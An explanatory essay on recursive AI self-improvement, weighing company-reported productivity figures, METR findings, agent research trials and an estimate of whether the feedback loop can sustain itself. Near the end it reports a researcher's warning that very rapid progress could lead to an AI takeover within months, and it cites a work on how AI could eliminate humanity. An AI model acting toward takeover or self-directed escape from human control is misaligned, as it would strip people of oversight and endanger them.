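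### Why a gain made once is not a loop

If the 1% saving in Gemini's training time had made all of Google's AI research 1% faster, an improvement that would otherwise have taken a year would arrive about three and a half days sooner. For research to keep accelerating itself, each gain would have to lead to another that is at least as large and takes less time.

Gains from improving a single component also run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, gives two reasons. First, some programs are already close to their maximum speed. A kernel that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Second, as a program improves, it takes up a smaller share of the total computing, so improving it further matters less. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only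 one of them. Making that process 52 times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.96 times as efficient. Making it another ten times as efficient raises the overall figure only to 1.996. Cunningham and his co-authors call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a self-improvement loop could run through a whole organization of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers, rather than a single program that rewrites itself, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making the next. It adds that growing AI participation is not enough to demonstrate such a loop. Most of the companies' own figures measure participation, so they cannot settle the question by themselves.

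### What the AI companies report

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported results from a test that the company runs on each new model. Claude, Anthropic's AI, is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

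This is strong evidence that the models got much better at one kind of work. It doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times as fast, and the company warns against reading the number that way. The speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code for a model that is very expensive to train.

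Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In March 2026 the company asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

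There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is little guide to productivity in 2026, but it shows how wrong people can be about their own productivity. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

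The evidence on research judgement is more mixed. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model higher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time.

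In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

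According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Anthropic said that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If that 26% took no human time and staff could move freely to the rest, total output would rise by about 35%. Claude also helps with the other 74%, so the full effect could be larger, but this figure does not measure it.

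OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organization. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

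An agent's workday is not necessarily worth a person's, however. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI believes the agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures do.

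All these company figures are self-reported, and both companies have reasons to present themselves as leaders. But they also published many of the caveats above, so any errors are more likely to come from the difficulty of measuring research than from outright exaggeration.

### Can agents do open-ended research?

Most tests of automated research give the AI a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different design, called a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could not look up the answers online. They had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

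The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The AI agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas were similar to the human researchers'.

The agents made poor decisions about what to do with those ideas. They dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests and settled on less interesting ones. One planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Automated reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later criticized, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments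 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, almost all of the same failures recurred.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, so reviewer bias is unlikely to explain the result. A more important limitation, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies depends on this kind of research.

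Anthropic argues that AI development depends less on open-ended research than people think. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar case in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI suddenly became very good at, because both reward working persistently through many fairly easy improvements.

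AI could plausibly speed up its own development through tasks like making code run faster, where an agent can measure each attempt in minutes. The case is less convincing for choosing a new network design, where experiments on small models can mislead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same distinction and expects AI to help most where results are easy to check. AI might then improve very quickly at optimizing programs without getting much better at other work, though its discoveries in optimization could also help with that work.

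### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and his co-authors also try to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration and give rough numbers for each part of the loop.

1. They estimate how well research pays off. The efficiency of training algorithms has roughly tripled each year, while companies have also tripled their research staff and the computing they use for experiments. This gives returns to research, r, of about 1, so 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient.

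2. They estimate how much better algorithms improve the models. They measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A model trained with 1% more computing scores about 0.065 points higher, and they assume that 1% better algorithms have the same effect.

3. They work out the threshold. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by at least the 1% that produced them. One whole point therefore has to raise it by about 15%, since 1/0.065 is about 15.

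4. They compare this with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, each point was worth about 9%, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4.

On these numbers, the feedback has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. If a company raised its research effort by 1%, perhaps by hiring, the resulting better algorithms would produce better AI, which would add about 0.56% more effort, then 0.32%, and so on. The total gain in efficiency would level off at about 2.3%, compared with 1% without the feedback.

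The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the staff's own estimates and covers only labour, while research also needs computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total only about 1.6-fold. Each point would then be worth about 3%, a fifth of what the loop needs.

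Naam reaches a similar but more pessimistic conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026. He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion, the blog that published the essay, he argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each increase in capability brings a smaller speedup, and that continued acceleration would take exponentially more chips and money. Naam still expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

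But other assumptions make the loop look stronger. The 15% threshold depends on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table shows how the threshold changes with the rate if everything else in the calculation stays the same, including the yearly tripling of research effort.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
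|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI published the tenfold estimate in February 2026, and it covers the whole process of making a model, not only the first stage of training. If it is right and each point is worth 9%, the loop would already be strong enough. The calculation could also be wrong in the other direction. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this is making companies' total research effort grow faster than threefold a year, the returns to research are lower than the calculation assumes.

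The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the later points may have been worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and his co-authors think the feedback is getting stronger, since the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation also leaves out a separate financial loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This loop is slower because factories have to make the chips.

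### Has progress itself become faster?

If AI were greatly speeding up its own development, we might expect new models to improve faster. In the spring of 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index had started rising faster in early 2024, before there were coding agents that could work for hours, so they cannot have caused that change.

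By November 2026 there was newer evidence from inside Anthropic. METR had studied the company's progress using unpublished data, including Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. In the passage that Noahpinion quotes, METR says it could confidently determine that an acceleration in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

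These two statements deserve different degrees of confidence, because METR could check whether training compute had grown faster, but the 80% is explicitly a guess. Anthropic may also have gained from new ideas, better data, more staff or more computing for experiments, and outsiders can't see the information needed to separate these effects. Still, because METR is independent of Anthropic, its conclusion is stronger evidence than a survey in which employees rate their own productivity.

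The size of the acceleration is harder to establish. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, says Anthropic acknowledged in November that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. He is a commentator who made a video about the subject for an advocacy group, and "could be" allows for a much smaller increase. If the pace has doubled and METR's guess is right, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and without it the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. That is a large effect for a technology to have on its own development, but much smaller than a multiple of 4, 8 or 52.

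Some forecasters reacted strongly to METR's report. The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano said very rapid progress could lead to an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi himself put the chance of a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than even. He also thought people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

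A doubled pace could begin a self-sustaining acceleration, or it could level off once AI has taken over the tasks it does well. The leading companies have kept adding chips and staff, so their results don't show what would happen if only AI were improving. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found both faster progress and diminishing returns, with each further unit of progress requiring more resources than the last. They estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.
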